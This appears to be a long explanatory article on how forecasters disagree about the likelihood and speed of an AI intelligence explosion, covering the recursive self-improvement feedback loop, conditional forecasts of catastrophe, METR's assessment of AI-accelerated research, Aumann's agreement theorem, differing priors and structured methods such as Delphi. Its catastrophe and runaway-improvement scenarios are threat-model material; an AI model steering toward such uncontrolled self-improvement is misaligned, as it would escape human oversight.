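# Resolving disagreement about AI takeoff probabilities through joint review of evidence and reasoning

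## What a takeoff probability is and why estimates differ

An intelligence explosion is a runaway loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. In November 2026 the AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of one before 2029 at about 20%. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%, according to their host, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

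Figures like these are takeoff probabilities. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how fast it will be and how likely a sharp acceleration is. Since 2008, some of them have tried to settle the dispute through joint review, in which people with different estimates examine each other's evidence and reasoning and then estimate again. This can bring the estimates closer together, help the participants understand each other better, or make the forecasts more accurate, and any of these can happen without the others. How much joint review can achieve depends on what the estimates measure and why they differ.

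### What counts as takeoff

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic output instead. In Christiano's slow takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, far above anything the world economy has sustained. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the two definitions give different results if an AI company makes rapid gains internally before releasing anything, because capability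 would rise sharply while output barely changed.

Forecasters can also look at the rate of AI progress itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts handled the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. A forecaster who sets a threshold such as a tripling of the pace therefore also has to specify how the pace will be measured.

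### The feedback loop

The acceleration at issue is usually a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software on a roughly fixed stock of hardware. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1966 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one. In the software version that Erdil described to Patel, a company has a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from data that AI generates. Its AI systems become good enough to do AI research and find ways to get more out of the same pool. The improved systems are better researchers, so they find further improvements. If this loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, it might pack ten years of progress into six months.

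Whether it would keep going depends heavily on the returns to research effort. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called these returns on cognitive reinvestment and identified them as the key issue. Suppose, as a toy model, that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields *r* doublings of software efficiency, and that on fixed hardware the AI workforce grows in step with efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so successive doublings get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. With *r* = 2, the effort required rises by a factor of only 1.41 each time, so if one doubling takes six months, the next takes about 4.2 and the one after that three. With *r* = 0.5, the effort required quadruples each time, and the doublings take six months, then twelve, then twenty-four.

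In this model ideas get harder to find at any value of *r*, so diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They took this as a reason to think an explosion less likely.

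Computing power for experiments is another limit. If a training run takes a month, a cleverer researcher can choose better runs but still waits a month for each result. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents whose intelligence affected which idea they tested next but not how long the test took. An agent that always picked the best available idea could be at most ten times as fast as one that picked it a tenth of the time and otherwise guessed. When tests took 100 times as long, the agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Luuk mainly had physical science in mind and accepts that purely digital work allows much quicker trial and error. The argument applies to AI software only to the extent that progress there requires large, slow experiments.

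Estimates also differ because people disagree about whether some research tasks will resist automation. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, research goes only ten times faster. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep doing some of the work, because AI can take over whatever they can specify as a task but not the hard-to-formalise work in between. Patel (2026) expects the opposite in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, arguing that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI has already mastered, since a company can check whether a new training recipe produces a better model.

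### Takeoff, timelines and catastrophe

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, while takeoff concerns how fast it progresses from there. People often conflate the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes six things that someone's "timeline" might refer to, including the arrival of a particular capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. A question with a date, such as the one about 2029, involves both timelines and takeoff, so a low probability may reflect doubt about either.

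Conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities given on the supposition that some other event has happened, help to pull these apart. The probability of catastrophe by way of a takeoff is the probability that AI automates AI research by some date, times the probability of a sharp acceleration given that automation, times the probability of catastrophe given both. Here are three invented forecasters:

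| | Automation by 2029 | Sharp acceleration, given automation | Catastrophe, given both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Ana and Ben have the same timeline and the same fear of what a takeoff would bring. They differ only over whether automation leads to one, and that makes Ana's total four times Ben's. Ben and Cleo report identical totals and agree on none of the three factors. (Catastrophes that need no takeoff would add a further term to each total.)

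Luuk extends this approach by breaking a fast catastrophe into six conditions and tracing disagreement to whichever condition a person finds implausible. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people tend to accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world soon after arriving. Williams adds that each claim is about both where AI is heading and how fast, so a person can accept the direction but doubt the speed.

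### How evidence changes an estimate

The effect of new evidence is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The new odds of the claim are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

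Suppose a forecaster who assigns a 20% probability to an intelligence explosion learns that a leading company's pace of progress has doubled. She judges this three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and her probability rises to 43%. A forecaster who started at 50% and applied the same ratio would end at 75%. The first forecaster would need a ratio of 4 to reach 50%.

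Choosing the ratio is the hard part, because it depends on what the person already knew. Many people shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic, and Mowshowitz asked what they had expected it to contain. Someone who already believed the companies' own accounts of their internal pace had little to learn from METR's confirmation, so their ratio should have been close to 1.

### Four kinds of disagreement

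Two forecasters may give different estimates because they define the question differently, have seen different evidence, interpret the same evidence through different models, or started from different priors. A prior is the probability a person assigns before considering the evidence in question.

Estimates can differ widely depending on how the outcome is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These are timelines rather than takeoff forecasts, but both dates come from the same survey and the two outcomes sound similar.

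The largest differences in evidence are between people inside the AI companies and people outside them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

Full disclosure would not have ended the argument, because METR also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Public data can also be interpreted in different ways. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Patel counts this among the evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress dramatically. Narayanan looked at Anthropic's chart from the same publication and sees no sign that an intelligence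 explosion is near. He reasons from software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster.

People's priors often depend on what they compare AI to. Someone who thinks first of electricity, which took decades to raise factory productivity, will start with a lower probability than someone who thinks of the Industrial Revolution, when economic growth itself sped up.

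Careful wording can remove differences over definitions, and sharing data can remove some of the differences in evidence. Sarma et al. conclude that substantial disagreement remains after both, since even colleagues with similar training and identical data often disagree widely about timelines and risk.

### How AI researchers split

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 must have both ranked automation among the top risks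 and voiced such doubts. These views are compatible. Many interviewees feared that automated research would amplify every other AI danger, or that institutions would fall behind, and neither fear requires explosive growth.

The interviewees' doubts correspond closely to the quantities in the feedback loop. They cited computing power as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

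Opinions also differed by employer, with company researchers mostly seeing a clear path to automated AI research and academics more often seeing major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail first-hand. Academics said decades of unkept AI promises had made their culture sceptical, and one said that a person who raised the subject could be derided as a crackpot. Some interviewees added that people who expect this automation tend to join the companies, and that companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors. The split reflects differences in evidence, priors and incentives, but the interviews cannot show how much each contributes.

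Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, did not sample at random, and relied on one author to develop the coding categories. The interviews are also old by the field's standards. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September 2026, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

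### Whether one number is enough

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) objects to asking for a single probability because it mixes randomness with ignorance, and ignorance dominates in AI risk. Lohn gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three faces that nobody has seen. Only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a *Belief* of 1/6 that a star will come up. Up to four faces could have one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who extrapolates from the visible faces would put the probability at 1/3.

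Lohn writes an expert's position as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the corresponding probability is C/(C + N). The probability formula doesn't include ignorance, so a 25% based on solid knowledge looks the same as a 25% based on almost none.

In one study of AI extinction risk, a sceptical group gave a probability of 0.1% and a concerned group gave 25%, a 250-fold gap. Lohn shows that both groups could hold the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group's were (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). They would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they know. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would settle this, but Lohn infers from their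 stated arguments that their Beliefs did differ. He recommends that people keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

The method works less well with several experts. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, and the rest of their confidence counts as ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the rest counts as certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined figure is 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the combination rule. Lohn concedes that the available rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable.

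An older reply, dating back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, is that people have to act, and acting commits them to a probability. Sarma and colleagues partly resist this, noting that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable each one is. But a planner with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each, and that choice implies some weighting.

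Suppose a bet on Lohn's die costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if a star comes up. A Belief of 17 cents and a Plausibility of 67 cents do not settle whether to take the bet, because the price lies between them. A bettor who extrapolates from the three visible faces values the bet at 33 cents and declines. A bettor who treats each unseen face as equally likely to be starred or blank values it at 42 cents and accepts. Both have seen the same three faces, but they disagree because they have different priors about the other three.

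## Whether shared evidence should produce agreement

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior cannot knowingly disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. People who know the theorem still disagree, including forecasters of AI takeoff, so at least one of its conditions must fail in practice. It matters which one fails, because joint review can supply missing evidence and correct mistakes in reasoning but may do nothing about differing priors.

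### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows that two people's current probability estimates must be equal if they began with the same prior over every possible state of the world, update on what they learn without error, and have common knowledge of those estimates. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

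Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's estimate, as a version of Aumann's own example shows. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1, so Alice estimates 1/2, and Bob, who has ruled out only 4, estimates 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the estimates still differ. They are not common knowledge, because Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his. As far as he knows, the number could be 3, in which case Alice could not tell whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

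Suppose Bob now states his 1/3 aloud. Both then know, and know that the other knows, that the number is not 4. If it were 3, Alice would now be sure of that and would lower her probability to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Bob can rule out 3 and also moves to 1/2.

Aumann's proof is short. It starts with all the states of the world that are still possible given only what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice's private information divides this set into parts, and her estimate must be the same in every part, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. If it is 1/2 in every part, it is 1/2 over the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Both estimates are therefore the probability of the same event over the same set under the same prior, so they must be equal.

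Real people are never ideal reasoners with perfect common knowledge, but most of the theorem's conditions can be loosened a good deal. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004), which reviews the later literature, reports that people who are nearly certain of each other's estimates can still disagree, but only by an amount that shrinks as their certainty grows. Similar results hold for people who make mistakes but want to reason as close to ideally as they can. The theorem still fails if people don't share a common prior.

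### Reaching agreement by taking turns

Alice and Bob's exchange is a simple case of a general procedure in which two people take turns announcing their estimates, each revising in light of the last announcement. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that if the two people have a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of information, they will agree after finitely many rounds. They may show no visible progress before then, since for any number of rounds, one can construct a case in which both repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last step and then agree.

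*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite exchange of estimates in which nobody claims certainty could be the opening of a perfectly rational conversation. In one of its examples, two people both keep saying 25% and then both jump to 75%. A transcript in which neither debater moves therefore doesn't prove by itself that either is being unreasonable.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) proved that two honest people can come close to agreement in a limited number of messages, however much each of them knows. He had expected to find that honest people disagree because they lack the time to tell each other enough. If the two will tolerate a gap of ε, and a probability δ of still being further apart than that, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages. Getting within 10 percentage points with 90% probability takes at most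 1,000 messages, and getting within 25 points with 75% probability takes at most 64.

The bound comes from tracking the average square of an estimate over all the ways the world might be. This average rises as information arrives, because estimates spread out from the prior towards 0 and 1. As long as the two people would still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so the process has to stop within 1/(δε²) messages.

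In Aaronson's example of such a conversation, Bob gives an event a 5% chance and Alice replies that she gives it 90%. She should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, perhaps 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. If she expected him to move only to 15%, she would be assuming that one of them was not an ideal reasoner with the shared prior. In ordinary arguments, by contrast, Cowen and Hanson observe that people can reliably predict that their opponent's next statement will fall on the opponent's usual side. Holding firm in one dispute can be rational, but doing so predictably across many disputes is hard to reconcile with the theorem's conditions.

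Agreement does not make an estimate accurate. Two people who ignored their evidence and both said 50% would agree immediately. Aaronson computes the chance of agreement from the shared prior, so his result guarantees nothing if that prior is badly wrong about the world. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the estimate two people agree on will be approximately correct.

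### Why averaging can give the wrong answer

Agreement of this kind also differs from compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob both start with odds of 1:9 on an intelligence explosion, a probability of 10%. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises their odds to 3:9, or 25%. They already agree, and averaging their estimates would leave them at 25%. But their combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the prior odds from 1:9 to 9:9, so once they share it, both should raise their estimates to 50%.

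If both had instead read the same report, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and both should stay at 25%. They cannot tell which situation they are in from the estimates alone. Two forecasters who both rely on METR's findings about Anthropic give each other little confirmation, while a company researcher and an economic historian who reach 25% separately may give each other a lot.

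Two people who exchange estimates can agree and still miss the conclusion their combined evidence supports, if they don't know whether that evidence overlaps. An online review titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, like the 1982 paper, gives an example. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, possibly the same one, and both see heads. Each is 90% confident that the coin favours heads. After they exchange estimates, both should be about 94% confident. If they had also said which toss they saw, both would have ended at 90% for the same toss or 99% for different tosses.

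In another of the review's examples, exchanging estimates conveys no information at all. Two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the results match. Both say one in six whatever they rolled, so neither learns anything, however often they exchange estimates. If one of them reveals their roll, the other knows whether the results match.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such failures are rare in a mathematical sense, because with slightly uneven dice each roll would produce a different exact estimate, from which the listener could work out the roll. But people round their estimates to figures like "about 25%", and few listeners could work backwards from an exact figure anyway. Aumann makes a related point with coin tosses. Someone who has seen one head and someone who has seen three heads and a tail can both arrive at 2/3, so the listener can't tell how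 much evidence the estimate is based on. Participants in a joint review avoid both problems if they share the evidence itself and where it came from.

### When the priors differ

Now give Alice a prior of 50% and Bob a prior of 1%, and let them share every piece of evidence and agree on what each is worth. The first piece has a likelihood ratio of 3. Alice's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75%, and Bob's from 1:99 to 3:99, which is about 3%. Her odds were 99 times his before the evidence and are 99 times his afterwards. Further independent pieces of the same strength have these effects:

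| Shared pieces of evidence | Alice | Bob | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.9% | 72 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.3% | 82 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 45% | 54 |
| 7 | 99.95% | 95.7% | 4 |

The gap in percentage points grows at first, although both people are updating correctly and in the same direction. An organiser who judged the review by that gap would stop it just as it was starting to work. Their probabilities are close together only after about seven pieces of evidence, with a combined likelihood ratio above 2,000.

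David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people with different priors watch the same unending stream of data, their probabilities for everything still to come will converge, provided that neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, simulates the process with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic starts out expecting heads on 11% of tosses and an optimist on 89%. After 600 tosses both expect heads about 64% of the time, with roughly one percentage point between them. They are still some way apart on the future as a whole. The largest gap between their probabilities for any statement about the remaining tosses has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, a different theorem covers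 a coin whose bias is fixed in advance, but the priors wash out in the same way.)

AI takeoff happens once or not at all, and until then forecasters must rely on indirect signs such as benchmark trends or the pace of work inside a company. Suppose two models of AI progress make identical predictions up to the day that AI does all of AI research, and differ only about what follows. Every observation before that day is equally probable under both models, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it gives no reason to favor either one. Real models overlap less than this, but the closer their near-term predictions are, the longer forecasters' priors will keep them apart. Blackwell and Dubins's result does not specify how long convergence takes, and much of the decisive evidence about takeoff might arrive only when it happens.

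In a 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, two groups of forecasters with opposing views worked together on the evidence that would change each side's mind, but they failed to converge. If they began with different priors, this could have happened without anyone making a mistake.

### Whether differing priors need a justification

The economist John Harsanyi held in the 1960s that rational people who have always had exactly the same information cannot have different priors, so any difference in their probabilities must come from differences in information. Aumann thought his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He did not think the evidence was conclusive, because these people may also suspect each other of systematic biases.

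*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, which the economist Robin Hanson wrote in 2006, two years before he debated takeoff with Yudkowsky, goes deeper by examining where priors come from. If you learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to make you believe that fleas sing, you would have reason to give up the belief. Hanson asks what follows if people apply the same scrutiny to the genes and upbringing that gave them their priors.

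He imagines a standpoint from which Alice does not yet know which prior she will receive, and calls her beliefs there her pre-prior. To be consistent, she should arrive at her actual prior by updating the pre-prior on who got which prior. Under the pre-prior, the probability of an intelligence explosion must therefore be 50% if Alice gets the high prior and Bob the low one, and 1% if the priors are swapped. This means Alice must believe that an explosion is fifty times as likely if she is the one with the high prior. If she thinks that who gets which prior has nothing to do with the future of AI, the two probabilities must be equal, and her prior must be the same as Bob's.

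Ordinary causes of differing attitudes do not supply the link Alice needs. Siblings get their genes through the same random process, and nobody inherits a gene for optimism because optimism is warranted. Much the same is true of children who absorb different outlooks from the adults around them. If Alice has reason to think her upbringing gave her a more accurate outlook than Bob's, Hanson would count that reason as information she can share with him.

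The argument is powerful because it requires only that Alice and Bob each be consistent, not that they agree about anything. But it doesn't prove that their priors must match, since Alice can keep hers by insisting that she was the lucky one. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online commentary, considers the argument worth careful thought but not clearly right.

Aaronson rejects the idea of a common prior. He notes that five-year-olds at Sunday school don't form their beliefs by updating a shared prior over all possible religions. Nothing in genetics or physics would determine such a prior, and deriving one from mathematics requires arbitrary choices, such as which programming language to use when measuring how simple a hypothesis is. Aaronson grants that some priors are more rational than others but doubts that exactly one is rational. He argues that Alice can calculate what she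 would believe with Bob's prior, but that this gives her no reason to adopt it. Yudkowsky replies that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so discovering that a biased process helped shape a prior is not enough reason to discard it.

Hanson's argument is useful in practice even to those who side with Aaronson. Much of what forecasters call a prior comes from things they once learned. For example, a person who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did has read some history, and can explain it to someone who was thinking of the Industrial Revolution. Whatever they can explain to each other is evidence, and only the rest is a true difference in priors.

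### Whether disagreements are honest

Cowen and Hanson turn from what is rational to what people regard as rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because the parties break standards that they hold others to. Most people complain when others overrate their own judgment without evidence, but most also do it themselves. In one survey, 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field.

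A prior belief that "I reason better than others" could produce endless disputes on every subject, since each person would discount what the others said. DNA is far too small to encode opinions on all the topics people argue about, but it could easily encode this one belief. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, usually because people deceive themselves rather than lie.

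They support this with a rough calculation. If one person in 10,000 were an honest truth-seeker free of such self-flattery, and two billion people each had 100 long conversations, about 1,000 pairs of these truth-seekers should have recognised each other and stopped disagreeing on the subjects where self-flattery matters. They know of no such pairs, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships. Even academics who accept the theory keep disagreeing with one another.

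This evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody had searched for the pairs. The inference also holds only if self-flattery is the main source of disagreement. Aaronson settled on differing priors as a less misanthropic explanation for persistent disputes than the view that someone must be dishonest, irrational or indifferent to the truth. A fair test for takeoff would be whether each side can name a specific assumption on which they differ. If they are left only with a conviction that the other side reasons badly, Cowen and Hanson's diagnosis becomes more plausible.

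### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers study this problem as peer disagreement, in which two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it reach different conclusions. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. They have done this many times and are right equally often. Christensen holds that each should become much less confident in her own answer, and roughly as confident in her friend's, because the disagreement is evidence that someone made a mistake and nothing yet shows who.

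Adam Elga defends the same conclusion, known as the equal weight view. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if the two of you disagreed, you were as likely to be right as your friend. Getting $43 gives you no reason to change that assessment. Elga adds that if you could favour your own answer each time, you could go through a long list of disagreements, count yourself right in most of them, and conclude that you were the better judge without checking any of the answers.

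Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, Alice says 20%, and Bob, having misread it, says 80%. The equal weight view tells both to move to 50%, so Alice must abandon the correct answer because Bob's misreading counts as much as her sound reasoning. Kelly agrees that the disagreement is evidence, but he thinks people must weigh it together with the original evidence, and that whoever read that evidence correctly may be entitled to move less. But Bob also believes he read it correctly, and Kelly's rule gives neither of them a way to find out who did.

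Diners who disagree about a restaurant bill can check it with a calculator. Takeoff forecasters can also check parts of their dispute, such as a spreadsheet error or a misquoted figure, and conciliating first and then checking works well for those parts. It is less clear that they are peers on the rest. Elga himself says that in large, complex disputes, people disagree about so many related questions that each may have independent grounds to doubt the other's judgment, and then equal weight does not apply. Someone who thinks a colleague has also misjudged scaling trends and the history of technology may not regard that colleague as a peer on takeoff.

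In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart (2021) question Christensen's starting assumption that a peer's dissent is a sign of error. If rational people with the same evidence can disagree, the dissent may show only that their priors differ.

### How the same evidence can push people apart

In the examples so far, Alice and Bob agreed about how strongly each piece of evidence counted, so their probabilities always moved in the same direction. Nielsen and Stewart show that rational people can also move in opposite directions after learning the same thing. Suppose two polling experts, both reasoning correctly, are forecasting an election in which each of two parties has two candidates. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning and the other gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries. The expert who started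 at 42% thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and drops to 33%, while her colleague thinks it has picked the strongest candidate in the race and rises to 67%.

Such divergence occurs exactly when the likelihood ratio of the news is below 1 for the person with the lower estimate and above 1 for the person with the higher one. In the takeoff debate, different background models can easily produce such opposing ratios. Suppose Alice and Bob both put an intelligence explosion at 40%, then learn that a company has doubled its pace of progress while tripling its computing power. Alice had expected the extra computing power to add little, so she credits automated researchers with most of the gain and applies a ratio of 2. Bob had expected three times the computing power to triple the pace without any help from AI. He takes the shortfall as a sign that ideas are getting harder to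 find and applies a ratio of 1/2. Alice goes to 57% and Bob to 25%.

Trust in sources can have a similar effect. *Polarization and Disagreement*, a research blog post from CAS LMU, notes that small differences in background beliefs, even if only about how reliable various sources are, can grow into large differences of opinion. An outsider who thinks AI companies exaggerate to please investors will assign a different ratio to a company's report than an employee will.

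The economist Tuval Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that news about how two questions are connected can increase people's disagreement about both. In an example that applies his numbers to AI, Alice gives early automation of AI research and a sharp acceleration a 62.5% chance each, while Bob gives each 37.5%. They then learn only that either both will happen or neither will. Alice's probability for each rises to 75% and Bob's falls to 25%, because ruling out the mixed outcomes makes each of them more confident in the combination they already thought more likely. Danenberg also shows that such a gap can persist however much of this kind of evidence arrives, since it never reveals which of the two combinations is true.

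These models can justify only some disagreement. An ideal reasoner's current estimate is the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so she cannot predict which way it will move. The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that real polarisation is often predictable. If Alice and Bob can both predict that reading the same dossier will make each of them more confident in their own side, they are not standard Bayesian reasoners, whatever their background models.

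In a joint review, forecasters can write down, before they see a result, how probable they think each possible result is if an explosion is coming and if it is not. These estimates fix their likelihood ratios in advance. If Alice and Bob had done this, they would have discovered before the company published anything that they disagreed about the effect of extra computing power, and they could have looked for evidence on that instead.

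## Procedures for experts who disagree

Forecasters who write down their likelihood ratios before a result arrives are following a simple procedure. Researchers have designed more elaborate ones since the 1950s, mostly for subjects other than AI, because open meetings of experts often go wrong. A senior or talkative member may dominate, or the first number mentioned may pull later estimates towards it. Experts may also misunderstand each other because they use one word for two things, and some are better forecasters than others. No procedure deals with all of these problems, and only some are designed to produce agreement.

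| Procedure | Main problem it addresses | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Dominance by senior or vocal members | An average of the final private estimates |
| IDEA | Anchoring and ambiguous questions | An average, with or without weights |
| Sheffield framework | Experts who must give one answer but won't abandon their own | A consensus on what an impartial observer would believe |
| Cooke's method | Unequal skill | An average weighted by test performance |
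| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents who each choose tests that suit them | A joint test and a statement of what remains in dispute |
| Double crux | Talking past each other | A question on which the disagreement depends |

### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator recruits 5 to 20 experts from different specialities and sends them the same question, such as how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029. Each expert privately returns a numerical estimate and the reasons for it. The facilitator circulates the median and everyone's reasons, without names, and the experts answer again. This continues until the answers stop changing, usually after two or three rounds. The final forecast is the median or mean of the last round, with every expert counting equally. Anonymity lets people judge an argument without knowing whose it is and change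 their minds without embarrassment.

Rowe and Wright (2001) recommend this version in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. In the studies they reviewed, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five cases and less accurate in one, with two ties. Compared with the plain average of judgments from people who never interacted, Delphi was more accurate in 12 cases and less accurate in two, again with two ties. The second result is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because only five of the 12 studies found a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data.

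A count of wins also leaves out their size. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, had 227 people answer ten factual questions, with 11 groups using each method. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. But nobody in the experiment had special information, so the groups had little to pool. Delphi should do more for a panel whose members know different things, such as a company researcher and an economic historian.

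The feedback panellists see between rounds also matters. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some people only the group's average and others only the reasons behind the estimates. People who saw averages changed their forecasts more than those who saw reasons, but did not become more accurate. When people who saw reasons did change their forecasts, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate.

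Frederick Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. If that holds generally, Delphi should help more with AI timelines than with the probability of a sharp acceleration, though a single experiment from 1984 is weak evidence.

Delphi panels usually converge. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in RAND's trials, a wide spread of estimates in the first round typically narrowed in each later one. But panellists may only be drifting towards the median. In one study that Rowe and Wright cite, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. They advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts, as may well be the case with AI takeoff.

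In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The later comparisons suggest that he was too harsh, but most of them used students and simplified procedures. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. The safest conclusion is that using some structured method is better than using none.

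### Letting the experts talk

The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed at the University of Melbourne, keeps Delphi's private estimates and adds a discussion. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first investigates the question alone, then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes people consider how they might be wrong before they have a best guess to defend. For a quantity, such as how much AI has sped up research at a company, experts also say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range.

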